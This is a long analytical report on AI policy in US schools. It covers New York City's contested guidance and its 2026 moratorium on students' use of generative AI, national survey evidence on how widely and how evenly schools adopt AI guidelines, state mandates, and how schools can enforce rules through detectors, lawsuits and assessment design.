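| AI advisory council | Industry leaders, scholars, educators and school leaders | Mostly senior administrators and the ed-tech industry (council members); included Google and OpenAI (Chalkbeat) |
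| Parents and teachers | Took part in months of engagement | No say before publication, except through the advisory council (council members) |

People who had served on the district's groups disagreed too. Thomas Sheppard, who chaired the privacy group's subcommittee on parents, was pleased that the district had "partnered with parents and communities". Leonie Haimson, a privacy campaigner who sat on an AI working group, had complained in December that officials "stymied, sidelined and stonewalled" her group and would not name the AI products in schools, according to Gothamist's *NYC schools get AI guidance using red light green light model*. *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education’s AI Guidance*, published by her organisation, the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, added that the district had created no new privacy safeguards for AI, although the working group had recommended them.

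Both accounts could be true if officials heard parents' views on technology in general but did not let them work on the wording. Officials could then sincerely call the process a partnership, even though parents might find nothing of their own in the text. Shannon Edwards, chair of the privacy group's AI subcommittee, said she had heard from dozens of parents, teachers and others about the future of technology in schools, which fits this reading.

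The district stopped defending the process. In June a spokesperson told News 12 that the previous administration "hit the gas on AI without genuine family engagement". Most of the year of drafting took place before Kamar Samuels became chancellor in January. But he published the result, and under him the district had praised its partnerships only three months before the spokesperson's statement.

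### From public comment to a council majority

The campaign against AI in the city's schools began before the guidance appeared. Parents, teachers and students had formed the AI Moratorium Coalition the previous autumn, and about 1,500 people had signed a petition for a two-year pause by the day the guidance was released. The coalition rejected the comment period as a "sham", objected to the "cramped survey" and asked for in-person meetings.

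On 16 April the campaigners rallied outside City Hall. *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (Touré, 2026) reported in Politico that some of the people urging a moratorium were allies of the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. That week at least 18 senior district officials attended an ed-tech conference in San Diego that Google co-sponsored, according to *While we rally for a moratorium on AI, DOE officials mingle* (2026), a post on the campaigners' blog, NYC Public School Parents. Officials have good reasons to meet vendors, but the timing cannot have reassured parents who already thought the outcome was settled.

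At the end of April, the district withdrew a proposal for an AI-themed high school shortly before a meeting of the city's school board, the Panel for Educational Policy. More than 100 people came to testify about AI anyway, and the meeting lasted nearly seven hours, according to Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC*. When the comment period closed, educators had submitted 48% of the comments and parents 42%.

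"We missed the mark," Samuels said on 26 May. He had started the year believing school communities were afraid of AI. The feedback convinced him that they were angry and distrusted both public institutions and ed-tech companies. At that point he was considering restrictions mainly for the youngest children, especially those aged three to five.

The council members followed with their letter on 9 June, asking for an immediate pause. They complained that the draft did nothing to strengthen privacy, despite a critical state audit, and that officials were adding dozens of AI products to a staff website before finishing the rules. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, signed the letter, although the district had included friendly comments from her in its March announcement. The letter did not bind Mamdani, but it showed him that most of the council wanted a pause.

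At a council hearing later that month, officials struggled to say how many schools used AI products, or which ones. They also postponed the final guidance, partly because of what they called a "shifting national conversation", Chalkbeat reported. In July, Samuels asked principals to stop buying software until the rules were ready, except for essential needs. In Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026), a Manhattan principal said that schools had already built their budgets and chosen their programmes for the next year.

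### What the moratorium covers

Mamdani and Samuels announced the new policy on 2 September, eight days before term started. For the 2026–27 school year, it bans student-facing generative AI for children in 2-K, the city's classes for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's pupils.

| Grades | Students' use of generative AI | Individual screen time in class |
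|---|---|---|
| 2-K to 2 | Banned | None |
| 3 to 5 | Banned | At most 30 minutes a day, recommended |
| 6 to 8 | Banned | At most 45 minutes a day, recommended |
| 9 to 12 | AI literacy lessons, career programmes and approved pilots | No limit |

Students with disabilities keep their assistive technology, and English learners keep the tools they need. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. All high school students must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and its risks.

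The high school pilots involve five products, with at most five classes in each school and 50,000 students in total. Students will use Quill, a tool for close reading, for no more than 15 minutes a week, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Students in Intel's programme will spend one period a week designing AI projects for problems in their community. The mayor's office says the 50,000 students are about 5% of the student body. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) calculates that they are roughly 17% of high school students, which is the more useful figure because only high school students can take part.

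The moratorium reversed only the March guidance concerning students. Samuels confirmed in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2026) that the advice to teachers "hasn't changed".

Mamdani also promised to discontinue more than 38 products or disable their AI features, but did not name them. Reporters did not obtain the list until October. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) reports that several companies on it said their products did not use the prohibited kind of AI and that they did not know why officials had flagged them. The list also included a chatbot that the Education Department had developed itself. The department replied that it was restricting features, not necessarily whole products, and a handful of companies had already turned off the restricted features and received approval. Some confusion was likely, because in June officials had been unable to list the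 AI products in their schools.

Los Angeles Unified went further on the same day, announcing a one-year moratorium on generative AI on its devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students, including those in high school. The district had limited screen time earlier in the summer but had no specific rules on AI, and Mills Rodrigo reports that the decision surprised some of its own officials. Parents who had come to a committee meeting to demand a ban gave thanks instead.

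### Too much or too little?

Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, called the ban well-intentioned but wrong. He said educators were already using AI to give pupils faster feedback and to produce lessons that parents could use at home. The city is turning off the AI features of Amira, a reading tutor that 222 schools were using. If Amira was helping struggling readers, the ban will harm them.

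Jean-Claude Brizard heads Digital Promise, the non-profit that worked on the federal guide for developers. He told K-12 Dive that banning AI in school software was like removing added sugar from food, because both are everywhere. He would rather train adults to guide students. Erin Mote of InnovateEDU, an education non-profit, also dislikes limits counted in minutes, but she thinks the pause could give the district time to gather evidence on which tools work.

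Some of the business case against the pause is less relevant than it looks. *Mamdani to New York City kids* (Gioino, 2026) cites an open letter in which more than 250 chief executives asked for computer science and AI education in every US high school. New York's policy already requires AI lessons in high school, though two lessons a year may be fewer than the executives wanted. The investor Bill Ackman disagrees with the city more directly, since he promotes Alpha School, a private network that uses AI tutors to teach academic subjects for two hours a day.

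Mamdani said he had seen no studies showing that AI benefited younger pupils, except ones sponsored by companies that stood to profit. Shael Polakow-Suransky, a former deputy chancellor, described a Bronx class learning to convert fractions to decimals with an AI tutor. Many pupils eventually got the right answers, but few understood what they were doing, and the teacher was too busy with technical problems to help. One lesson is weak evidence, and pupils might have understood more with better teaching. The city cannot easily show what pupils gained or lost, because it has little hard data on how schools were using AI and declined to release the results of a survey asking schools about it.

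The campaigners called the policy a "step in the right direction" but said it didn't go far enough. They had asked for a two-year moratorium covering all grades, and they called the pilots "dangerous" because students would test products without a clear way to opt in or out. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the coalition, wanted more protection for teenagers, who may use chatbots as free therapy. Kelly Clancy, who leads Parents for AI Caution, told Education Week that the policy would not significantly change conditions for children, partly because the city seemed unlikely to enforce the screen limits strictly. When asked why he had chosen one year, Mamdani said the city could extend the ban if the results justified it.

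### Why the March guidance failed

Critics of the guidance seem to have cared more about what the rules contained than about who wrote them. Officials wrote both the guidance and the September policy, yet many of the same critics welcomed the policy. Campaigners had met the chancellor by then, which may have helped, but no one has reported that he gave them a place in the drafting. Still, a drafting group with more parents would probably have noticed how little the original guidance contained about children.

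Much of the anger in March came from the draft's neglect of students' own use of AI. But this doesn't explain why officials reversed course so sharply, because they could have added a cautious chapter on students in June, as they had planned. The September policy also offers little guidance on how teachers should respond when students use AI at home to cheat. That gap was among the main complaints about the draft, yet most of the critics accepted the new policy.

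The timing of the consultation did more damage. When Samuels released the draft, he wrote to parents that "AI is here" and asked them to comment on safeguards. Clancy thought the city should first have to prove that AI was better for her children than ordinary teaching. A survey about a traffic-light system was poorly suited to that argument, so people made it at rallies and board meetings. Public pressure did change the policy, so the campaigners were wrong to call the outcome a "foregone conclusion".

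The remaining possibility is that many parents opposed AI for young children and would have fought any guidance that allowed it. The petition supports this, because it began about five months before the guidance. So does Los Angeles, where parents won a broader ban even though their district had published no comparable AI guidance. Teachers elsewhere also had doubts. In an NPR/Ipsos poll reported in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), 55% said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work.

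Yet the draft clearly helped the campaign to grow. The petition gained about 1,500 signatures in the five months before 24 March, and at least as many again in the next two months. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), a commentary for the civic technology group BetaNYC, concludes that "parents forced this". It is safer to say that organised parents and teachers did, because nobody knows whether most of the city's parents support the ban. A few thousand people signed the petition in a system with around 900,000 pupils, and the published breakdown of the comments shows who wrote them but not what they wanted.

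Opposition to AI for young children was therefore probably the main cause of the moratorium, and the late consultation gave opponents something specific to criticize. If the district had asked parents in 2025 whether elementary pupils should use chatbots at all, it might have adopted a similar ban a year earlier, before schools had planned their lessons and budgets around the products.

### The Technology in Schools Coalition

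The city has promised to involve more people in the next decision. A new Technology in Schools Coalition will include students, educators, parent leaders, elected officials, advocates, union representatives and experts. It will study the moratorium and the pilots and publish recommendations in April 2027. These should inform the policy for the following school year, though the city has not promised to follow them.

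Two people have said publicly that they will serve on the coalition. One is Robert Carroll, a state legislator who has introduced a bill similar to the moratorium. The other is Julie Samuels, who heads the trade group Tech:NYC and wants high school students to have more access to AI career tools. The technology industry is therefore represented again, although the city's list of members does not mention companies. New York City Public Schools was still forming the coalition in late October, so the coalition will have about five months at most to do its work.

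The coalition may also lack the evidence it needs. The chancellor promised monitoring "from day one", but the district's policy page describes the plan for evaluating the pilots as "limited" and still in development. Even a good evaluation would cover only high school students, while the hardest question for April is what to do about younger students. The coalition could propose a small trial in elementary schools for children whose parents consent, but campaigners who object to testing products on teenagers are unlikely to accept this.

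## How widely and how evenly have guidelines been adopted?

New York City at least had rules for parents to fight over. In a national survey of US principals last winter, 58% reported no written policy on generative AI, although most states had published guidance by then. Headlines about "AI policies in schools" often mix up five different things:

1. An authority has published guidance.
2. A school or district has adopted a policy.
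3. Teachers and pupils know what it says.
4. Teachers have had training.
5. Classroom practice has changed.

Guidance, local policy and classroom practice can each change without the others. A state can publish guidance that few districts read, and a teacher can go back to handwritten essays without waiting for a policy.

### How many states have guidance?

Ballotpedia counted 35 US states with guidance as of August 2026. The highest recent count comes from Playlab, an organisation that helps educators build AI tools. Its directory, *AI State Policies* (2026), listed 37 states and Puerto Rico in June, and a later version lists 40 states and Puerto Rico as of September. The counts probably differ because their compilers disagree about whether a short advisory qualifies.

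A survey of state officials found less guidance than a count of published documents did. Education Week reported in September 2025 that 40% of the state technology officials surveyed said their state had issued guidance, up from 2% two years earlier. Governing's *Majority of States Issue AI Guidelines for Schools* put the number at around the same time at 28 states or more, which is more than half. Some states may not have answered the survey, or their officials may not have counted a two-page memo as guidance.

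District policies seldom mention the guidance. *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* (Britten, 2026) coded the published policies of 122 districts and schools in 38 states. About 63% of them were in states with official guidance, but only 15.6% of the 122 cited any. Others may still have used it, since a district can copy a paragraph without crediting the source.

### How many schools have a policy?

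The 58% figure comes from *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026), which surveyed 1,254 principals of public, charter and private schools between December 2025 and February 2026. Principals reported whether their school had a written policy "specifically addressing" generative AI, at the district or school level. At most 42% had one, and some of those policies may have been drafts. The paper dates these answers to June 2025, so more schools may have adopted a policy since.

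Fewer than 2% of the principals whom Campos and Singleton invited took part. They weighted the answers to match schools nationally, and they randomly varied the payment they offered to see whether including more reluctant principals changed the results. The differences between types of school remained largely the same. The 58% figure could still be wrong, because principals who care about AI may have been more likely to answer at every level of payment.

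Districts look much better prepared in CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 607 district technology leaders from January to March. In that survey, 79% of districts had guidelines for generative AI, up from 57% a year earlier. However, CoSN's figure includes districts that only added a line about chatbots to their existing rules on acceptable computer use. Only 38% had written a new AI policy, twice the share in 2025 and close to the principals' figure.

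### How many teachers have had training?

More teachers have had some AI training than have a formal policy, but much of the training is limited. Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, reports EdWeek Research Center surveys in which the share of teachers with no AI training fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 42% in winter 2026. In the winter 2026 survey, 22% had attended several sessions and 9% had ongoing training, so about a quarter had presumably attended only one session.

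Reported rates of staff training also depend on who is asked. CoSN found that 70% of districts were training teachers to use AI for instruction, or planned to that school year. Among Campos and Singleton's principals, 64% said staff had received some training by June 2025. But in Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 545 teachers in April and May 2026, only 44% said their school provided it. A principal and a teacher at the same school can truthfully give different answers if only a few staff were invited to a workshop.

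Training also may not cover the rules. Anthony Salutari, a Connecticut principal, told Education Week that his school began with lesson planning, scheduling and emails to parents, and found it harder to move on to teaching with AI. A teacher who has learned to write emails with a chatbot counts as trained, but may never have seen her district's policy on pupils' essays.

### Has practice changed?

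Many teachers have changed their assignments, mostly to keep AI out of them. In the Ipsos survey, 39% required more work by hand because of AI, 39% required more work in class, and 16% gave less homework. Only 13% had redesigned assignments so that pupils could use AI or were expected to.

These changes are compatible with many of the policies in Britten's sample. The largest group, 44.3%, allowed pupils to use AI only when the teacher authorised it, so a teacher who never authorises it is following the rules. However, Ipsos asked about changes made because of AI, and teachers might have made them without any policy. Ipsos also asked the same teachers about their school's policies, but its published results don't compare those who reported a policy with those who did not.

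Pupils report rather little teaching about AI. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 teenagers in April and May, found that 44% had ever discussed with a teacher in class when to use AI for schoolwork and when not to. Only 26% had discussed how to tell whether its answers were accurate. These figures are low for a country where 86% of students were using AI in 2025, according to polling that CoSN cites.

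### Why principals, teachers and pupils disagree

The surveys give very different answers about whether a rule exists.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| District technology leaders | Any guidelines on generative AI, including changes to older policies | 79% | CoSN |
| District technology leaders | A new policy specific to AI | 38% | CoSN |
| Principals | A written policy specifically on generative AI | At most 42% | Campos and Singleton |
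| Teachers | "A formal policy on student use of AI" | 33% | Ipsos |
| Teachers | "A formal policy on teacher use of AI" | 23% | Ipsos |
| Teenagers | AI is banned, or is allowed under rules they understand | 56% | Common Sense Media |

Much of the gap between district leaders and principals disappears when the questions are similar. The teachers' figures are likely lower because Ipsos let them answer only yes or no, and those who didn't know probably chose no. In a separate question, 52% of teachers said either that their school had offered no guidance or that they weren't sure what it was, and both leave a teacher with a suspicious essay in much the same position.

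Poor communication adds to the problem. Langreo (2025) reported in *Schools’ AI Policies Are Still Not Clear to Teachers and Students* that 60% of 990 educators disagreed that their district had made its AI policies clear to them. Some of their districts may have had no policy to explain.

RAND, a US research organisation, surveyed more than 16,000 students, parents, teachers, principals and district leaders in the first half of 2025. According to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace* (2026), 45% of the principals said their school or district had a policy on AI, while 34% of teachers reported one on academic integrity. The teachers' question was narrower, so comparing the figures doesn't show how many teachers were unaware of a policy that their principal knew about.

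Teenagers seem to know more about the rules than their teachers do, but they may be thinking of rules set by individual teachers rather than by the school. In December 2025, RAND asked middle and high school students specifically about schoolwide rules on AI for homework, and only about one in three reported one, according to K-12 Dive (full findings in Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026, *More Students Use AI for Homework*). In the Common Sense Media survey, 28% of teenagers said that the rules varied a lot from teacher to teacher.

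School leaders and teenagers disagree most strikingly about bans. Only 1% of CoSN's district leaders said their district banned AI, and about 6% of Campos and Singleton's principals said their school prohibited students from using it, but 23% of teenagers said their school banned it. Network filters may explain part of this gap. If a district approves one chatbot and blocks the rest, a pupil might reasonably call that a ban even though the district would not. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those switched to their own phone or another personal device.

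### Richer and poorer, larger and smaller

Schools with poorer pupils are behind, though how far depends on the measure. RAND found the widest gap in teacher training. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones, according to K-12 Dive. The share across all districts had risen from 23% to 48% in a year, so poorer districts made progress too. Based on districts' plans for autumn 2025, RAND expected the gap to persist.

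Campos and Singleton used a broader measure. They combined seven items into an index of "AI integration":

- the existence and scope of a written policy
- whether the school encourages pupils to use AI
- how early teachers began to use it
- how many tasks the principal uses it for
- plans for the next three years
- a licence for an AI tutor
- staff training

The economists then compared schools in standard deviations, a unit based on how much schools typically differ from the average. A school whose pupils were one standard deviation more disadvantaged scored 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower. The difference was small, but it appeared whether they measured disadvantage by free school meals, test scores or local incomes.

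The gaps between sectors were larger. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently, scored 0.23 to 0.33 lower than ordinary public schools, and private schools scored 0.39 to 0.44 lower. The economists suggest that any speed these schools gain from independence may not make up for the lack of a district office, or that they may have other priorities.

The second possibility is important for interpreting the index. A private school that had debated AI for a year and decided to keep it away from its pupils would score lower than one that bought an AI tutor in a hurry. New York's moratorium would probably have lowered the scores of most of its schools. Campos and Singleton found similar gaps with a narrower version that counted only the policy, the tutoring licence and staff training. Even that version rewards buying a product, so I would read the index as a measure of organised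 activity on AI and not treat a low score as a failure.

When the economists compared schools in districts of similar size, the disadvantage gap shrank by about 36%. Spending per pupil explained hardly any of the rest. It makes sense that district size would matter for guidelines in particular, because a policy takes about as much work to write for 800 pupils as for 80,000, and only the larger district is likely to have a lawyer and a privacy officer to write it.

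### Subjects and age groups

Research on subjects and age groups mostly covers who uses AI, with much less on who has rules for it. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues) cites a survey from autumn 2023 in which nearly one in five teachers used AI for teaching, with higher rates in English and social studies. Chatbots can also write the homework in those subjects, so ideally their teachers would have received guidance first, but none of the surveys above reports policies by subject.

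Middle schoolers are the least clear of all pupils about the rules, although their use of AI grew fastest in 2025. In RAND's December survey, only 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers said their school permitted AI for homework, though 63% of high schoolers were using it by then.

Disabled pupils may need different rules from their classmates. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of teenagers with a formal plan for special education or disability support had adjusted an AI tool to their learning needs, compared with 34% of those without one. Under a policy that covers only cheating, their teachers would have to guess which uses are aids and which are misconduct.

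### Universities and other countries

UNESCO's 2023 survey found little guidance anywhere, but more universities than schools had some. Only two institutions had anything close to a ban.

Universities have made progress on guidelines since then, but many have not finished. EdCentral's *UNESCO survey* reports that nearly two-thirds of the institutions in a later UNESCO survey had guidance on AI or were developing it. Media & Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal* cites a 2025 UNESCO survey in which 19% had a formal policy. The two figures are compatible if most universities were still drafting guidance or had issued it without making it formal policy.

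Neither figure represents universities worldwide. The two-thirds figure covers only institutions that host a UNESCO professorship or network, which are probably better connected than most. UNESCO described its survey of them as an "initial, foundational exploration".

The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, produced a more reliable count by auditing every university in the United Kingdom. It found that two-fifths had no publicly accessible AI policy, according to Times Higher Education's *University AI policies ‘promise support but deliver surveillance’* (2026). This was the case even in a rich country where 24 leading universities had announced shared principles three years earlier. Some of the universities without a public policy may have had internal rules that applicants could not read. The institute also complained that many of the published policies "use the language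 of education while operating as compliance instruments".

Figures from poorer regions look lower, though they come from different questions. IREX's *Higher Education AI Readiness Report*, based on university staff mostly in Africa and the Middle East, gives 34.2% on its measure of institutional policy and governance. A UNESCO and United Nations University study of 200 institutions in 19 Latin American countries, described in a presentation by Yamaguchi, found that 87% reported daily use of AI but only 26% had formalised their approach. The IREX figure isn't directly comparable with Britain's, because it is based on the impressions of individual staff, while Britain's is based on public documents.

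For schools, there seems to be no comparable count of policies in rich and poor countries. The largest international survey of teachers, the OECD's TALIS, covered 280,000 educators in 55 education systems in 2024, but its headline results on AI are about use rather than policy. Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 75% of teachers used AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and 14% in France. It gives an OECD average of about 41%, whereas School News' *New Zealand teachers use AI more than most OECD countries* gives 36%, perhaps because one figure is an average across all teachers and the other is an average across countries.

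The share of teachers who use AI is a poor measure of how far a country has adopted guidelines. New Zealand ranked third for teachers' use of AI, at 69%, yet School News describes it as behind other countries in developing a national strategy and framework. France is no poorer than New Zealand, but its teachers used AI far less.

### What did the mandates in Ohio and Tennessee achieve?

A law can make every district adopt a policy by a set date. Donadel (2026), in *Here are states’ 3 highest priorities in developing AI policy*, lists Arkansas, Illinois, Ohio and Tennessee as US states that require this. The list is already incomplete, since Idaho and Virginia have passed their own requirements. Donadel also says that all four states' requirements cover universities, but Ohio's applies to school districts, charter schools and specialised science and technology schools.

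Ohio's law deliberately made it easy for districts to copy the state's model policy. A district could meet the July 2026 deadline by adopting the model unchanged, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Ohio updates requirements for artificial intelligence in schools* (2025). The department had until the end of December 2025 to publish the model, so a district that waited for it could have as little as six months to consult people, write a policy and get school board approval.

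According to Children InfoBank, many Ohio districts had no formal policy before the deadline, though a few, such as Franklin and Tipp City, had already adopted their own. The state's school boards' association offered a second set of templates and saw no clear trend in whether districts were using them. There seem to be no published figures on how many districts met the deadline or how many copied a template word for word.

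A copied policy can still be useful. The Ohio model has schools warn parents about unsupervised AI use and forbids pupils to make harmful images of classmates or staff, as Government Technology reported, and a small district might not have thought of either. But a board that adopts the model without adding its own procedure for investigating misuse leaves teachers with no clear way to apply the rule. The law firm KJK advises in *Ohio’s July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026) that adopting the model makes a district compliant but not safe, and that the gap is widest in special education. Law firms have a financial interest in pointing out such gaps, but this one is easy to see in the policy's text.

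Researchers could settle the question fairly easily by comparing the policies that Ohio's school boards adopted with the state's model policy. If most boards changed only the district's name, the mandate mainly produced paperwork, but if many added the procedures missing from the model, it got districts to do work that voluntary guidance had not.

Tennessee should be the better test because its law dates from 2024, so its schools have had it longer. But national surveys are too small to show the law's effect. Campos and Singleton had about 25 principals per state on average, and Britten had about three districts or schools in each state she covered. Britten still concludes that legal mandates lead to local policies more reliably than advice does. That is nearly true by definition where districts obey the law, and it doesn't show whether the policies are any good. Her sample also can't show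 how many districts lack a policy, because she coded only those that had published something.

### Why adoption is slow and uneven

A shortage of staff time is a convincing explanation. In CoSN's survey, 58% of districts said they had too few people to support the technology used in teaching. The effect of district size also supports this explanation.

Schools that had at least $5,000 available for AI scored higher on Campos and Singleton's index, as did the 13% that had spent federal pandemic relief on AI. General spending per pupil made little difference. These budget measures did not explain why poorer schools were behind, so extra money for AI might raise activity everywhere without changing the gap.

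Many district officials don't want state requirements. No more than 18% of technology leaders wanted formal ones in any of the seven areas CoSN asked about, while clear majorities wanted non-binding guidance. One respondent blamed "unfunded mandates", which are requirements that come without the money to meet them, so a state that funded its mandate might meet less resistance. Voluntary texts such as California's model policy fit the preference for local control. The AFT's contract terms do too, though few districts have shown interest in them so far.

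Distrust probably slows training more than it slows rule-making. In the EdWeek Research Center's survey of 651 teachers in February and March 2026, 13% were not at all eager to learn about using AI in their teaching and 24% were only slightly eager. In the Ipsos survey, 40% of teachers thought AI's effect on education was negative and 9% thought it was positive. Yet people who distrust AI often want more rules for it, as New York's parents did. Principals who believed that AI had improved learning scored half a standard deviation higher on the integration index, the strongest association Campos and Singleton found. The principals' belief may have led their schools to act, or using AI may have persuaded them that it helped.

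In the early years, many districts also had other priorities. Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*, interviewed district leaders who focused more on getting teachers to use AI than on rules for students, mainly because they hoped AI would make teachers' jobs easier. New York's officials made a similar choice when they covered staff first in March 2026.

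CoSN's results make it plausible that fast-changing products delay policies, though no survey has tested this. A quarter of district technology leaders had never heard the term "agentic AI", which refers to systems that can carry out tasks with little human direction, such as logging in to a course and completing an assignment. These leaders would have to write the rules for such systems. Only 19% of districts had revised their rules for choosing teaching materials and technology to account for AI, even though vendors keep adding it to products that schools already own.

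The obstacles that principals named, such as cost, student misuse and teachers' lack of skill, did not predict how much their schools had done. Perhaps every school faces these obstacles, or perhaps schools discover them only once they start.

### Does joint drafting help?

None of the studies above shows that schools adopt guidelines more widely, or follow them better, when teachers, parents and companies helped write them. Britten comes closest, reporting that the "most durable" policies in her sample came from committees of teachers, students, parents and administrators. But she doesn't define durability or compare these policies with others, and data from a single point in time cannot show which policies will last.

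The larger surveys also don't show whether jointly written policies work better. Campos and Singleton asked principals whether a policy existed and what it covered, but not who wrote it, and CoSN and Ipsos published no results on authorship. Even if jointly written policies were found to work better, joint drafting might not be the reason, because districts that can convene a committee probably also have enough staff to carry out its decisions. A fair test would compare districts of similar size and wealth, record who helped draft the policy, and ask teachers and pupils a year later what the rules were.

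## How can the guidelines be enforced?

To enforce rules on AI, a school has to detect violations and be able to respond to them. Schools can discipline pupils and staff, but they often cannot prove what a pupil did and see little of how staff use AI. With vendors, the problem is usually that schools lack the power to respond. For example, a principal may see a forbidden feature on every laptop in the building but be unable to switch it off.

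### Why a pupil's use of AI is hard to prove

A teacher who suspects ordinary plagiarism can look for the source and compare the two texts, but a chatbot writes new text for each request, so there is no source to find. Experienced markers often fail to notice AI-written work. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted AI-written exam answers under the names of invented students, and reported in 2024 that markers had missed 94% of them.

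Many schools therefore turned to AI detectors, which look for telltale patterns in the wording. The early ones were poor. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023, after it caught only 26% of AI-written text in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American eighth graders.

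Detectors have improved much since then. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors and a free one. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even when another program had reworded the text to avoid detection. The others did less well, so a school needs to know which one it has bought. Tests like this use texts known to be either human or machine-made, but an essay fits neither category if a pupil rewrote a chatbot's outline in her own words and then accepted its suggestions for the last paragraph.

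Even a fairly good detector can produce many false accusations if few pupils cheat. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written work and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | If 200 essays are AI-written | If 50 essays are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 180 | 45 |
| AI-written essays missed | 20 | 5 |
| Honest essays flagged | 16 | 19 |
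| All flags | 196 | 64 |
| Share of flags that are false | 8% | 30% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but fewer of the pupils in the second cheated, so almost a third of the accusations there are wrong. A teacher with a flagged essay cannot tell which column applies to her class, because nobody knows how many pupils used AI. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest essays, about one flag in 46 in the second column would be false, so the false alarm rate matters more to an accused pupil than the vendor's headline accuracy.

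The risk also grows with each essay. At the 2% rate, an honest pupil who hands in 30 essays has a 45% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a pupil whose style resembles a chatbot's may be flagged repeatedly, and a teacher could easily take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

Investigating flags also takes time. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that Australian Catholic University recorded almost 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, though the university disputed the total. The university dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigation. In March 2025 it stopped using the detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company. Given these numbers, California's advice never to base a penalty on a detector's result alone looks sensible.

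### The Hingham lawsuit

A school with better evidence can win in court even if its rulebook barely covers AI. In December 2023, a pupil at Hingham High School in Massachusetts was working with a partner on a documentary script for a history course when Turnitin flagged their draft. The teacher checked the document's revision history and found that the pupil had spent about 52 minutes on the script, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours on theirs. Large blocks of text had been pasted in, and the notes cited books that do not exist.

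The school gave the pair failing grades on two parts of the project and let each start again alone. The pupil also got a Saturday detention and was initially kept out of the National Honor Society. His parents sued in 2024, arguing that the school had punished him for something it had never forbidden, because the student handbook had no rule on AI. They asked for an immediate order to correct his record before he applied to universities.

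Paul Levenson, a federal magistrate judge, ruled for the school in November 2024. The school's handbook banned plagiarism and the unauthorised use of technology, and pupils had also received separate written expectations about AI. Levenson thought this gave enough notice to a pupil who had pasted AI-generated text into an assignment without saying so. He did not have to decide whether milder uses of AI would count as cheating. American courts also give schools considerable latitude over discipline, so he could let the penalty stand without agreeing with it, as long as the school had acted reasonably.

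Schools should be careful about relying on this ruling, which was preliminary and decided only whether the family was likely to win. Hingham had the revision history and the invented books as well as the detector's flag, and what the pupil did would have broken almost any honesty rule. A school that punished a pupil for accepting a grammar checker's rewording, under a handbook that never mentioned such tools, would have a much weaker case.

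### Assessment that needs less policing

Some institutions have stopped trying to police every assignment. The University of Sydney divides its assessments into "secure" ones, which students complete under supervision, and "open" ones, in which they may use AI. The university then has to enforce its rules only in the secure assessments, but the open ones no longer prove what a student can do alone.

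Schools can also ask for notes and drafts as the work develops. Revision histories are useful, as Hingham found, but some programs can now fake them by typing out a finished text at human speed, with pauses and corrections. A short conversation about the essay is harder to fake, but five minutes with each of 120 pupils takes ten hours. A teacher could do it for one important assignment a term, or for the essays she has doubts about, but not every week.

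Supervised handwriting is cheaper, and many American teachers have already moved towards it. It works badly for some pupils, including those with dyslexia or a physical disability, who will need a keyboard and perhaps assistive software. A timed essay also tests less than a good research project. Schools that move all assessment into the exam hall will be able to enforce their rules, but they will no longer teach some of what those rules were meant to protect.

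### What managers can see of staff

Employers have clear power over staff. A teacher who breaks a district's AI policy can face a warning or a more serious penalty under her contract, but only if the district finds out.

Managers can see much of what staff do on school systems. An administrator can usually list the outside apps that staff have connected to their school accounts, and a network filter records the sites visited on school laptops. If the district has licensed a chatbot for staff, it may be able to inspect their conversations. But managers can't see when a teacher photographs an essay with her own phone and uploads it to a personal account over a mobile network. They would learn of it only if the teacher mentioned it or something went wrong.

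Students may be well placed to notice how their teachers use AI. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ella Stapleton, a business student at Northeastern University in Boston, had found an instruction to ChatGPT in her professor's lecture notes. She made a formal complaint and asked for a refund of more than $8,000 in tuition fees, partly because the course restricted students' own use of AI. The university rejected the claim, but the complaint had some effect on the professor, who told the newspaper that he should have looked over the material more closely.

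A ban on AI grading, like New York City's, is especially hard to check. A mark that a chatbot produced and a teacher approved at a glance looks the same as one the teacher considered carefully. A head of department could ask a teacher to explain a sample of her marks without needing to know how she reached them, which would also catch careless human grading.

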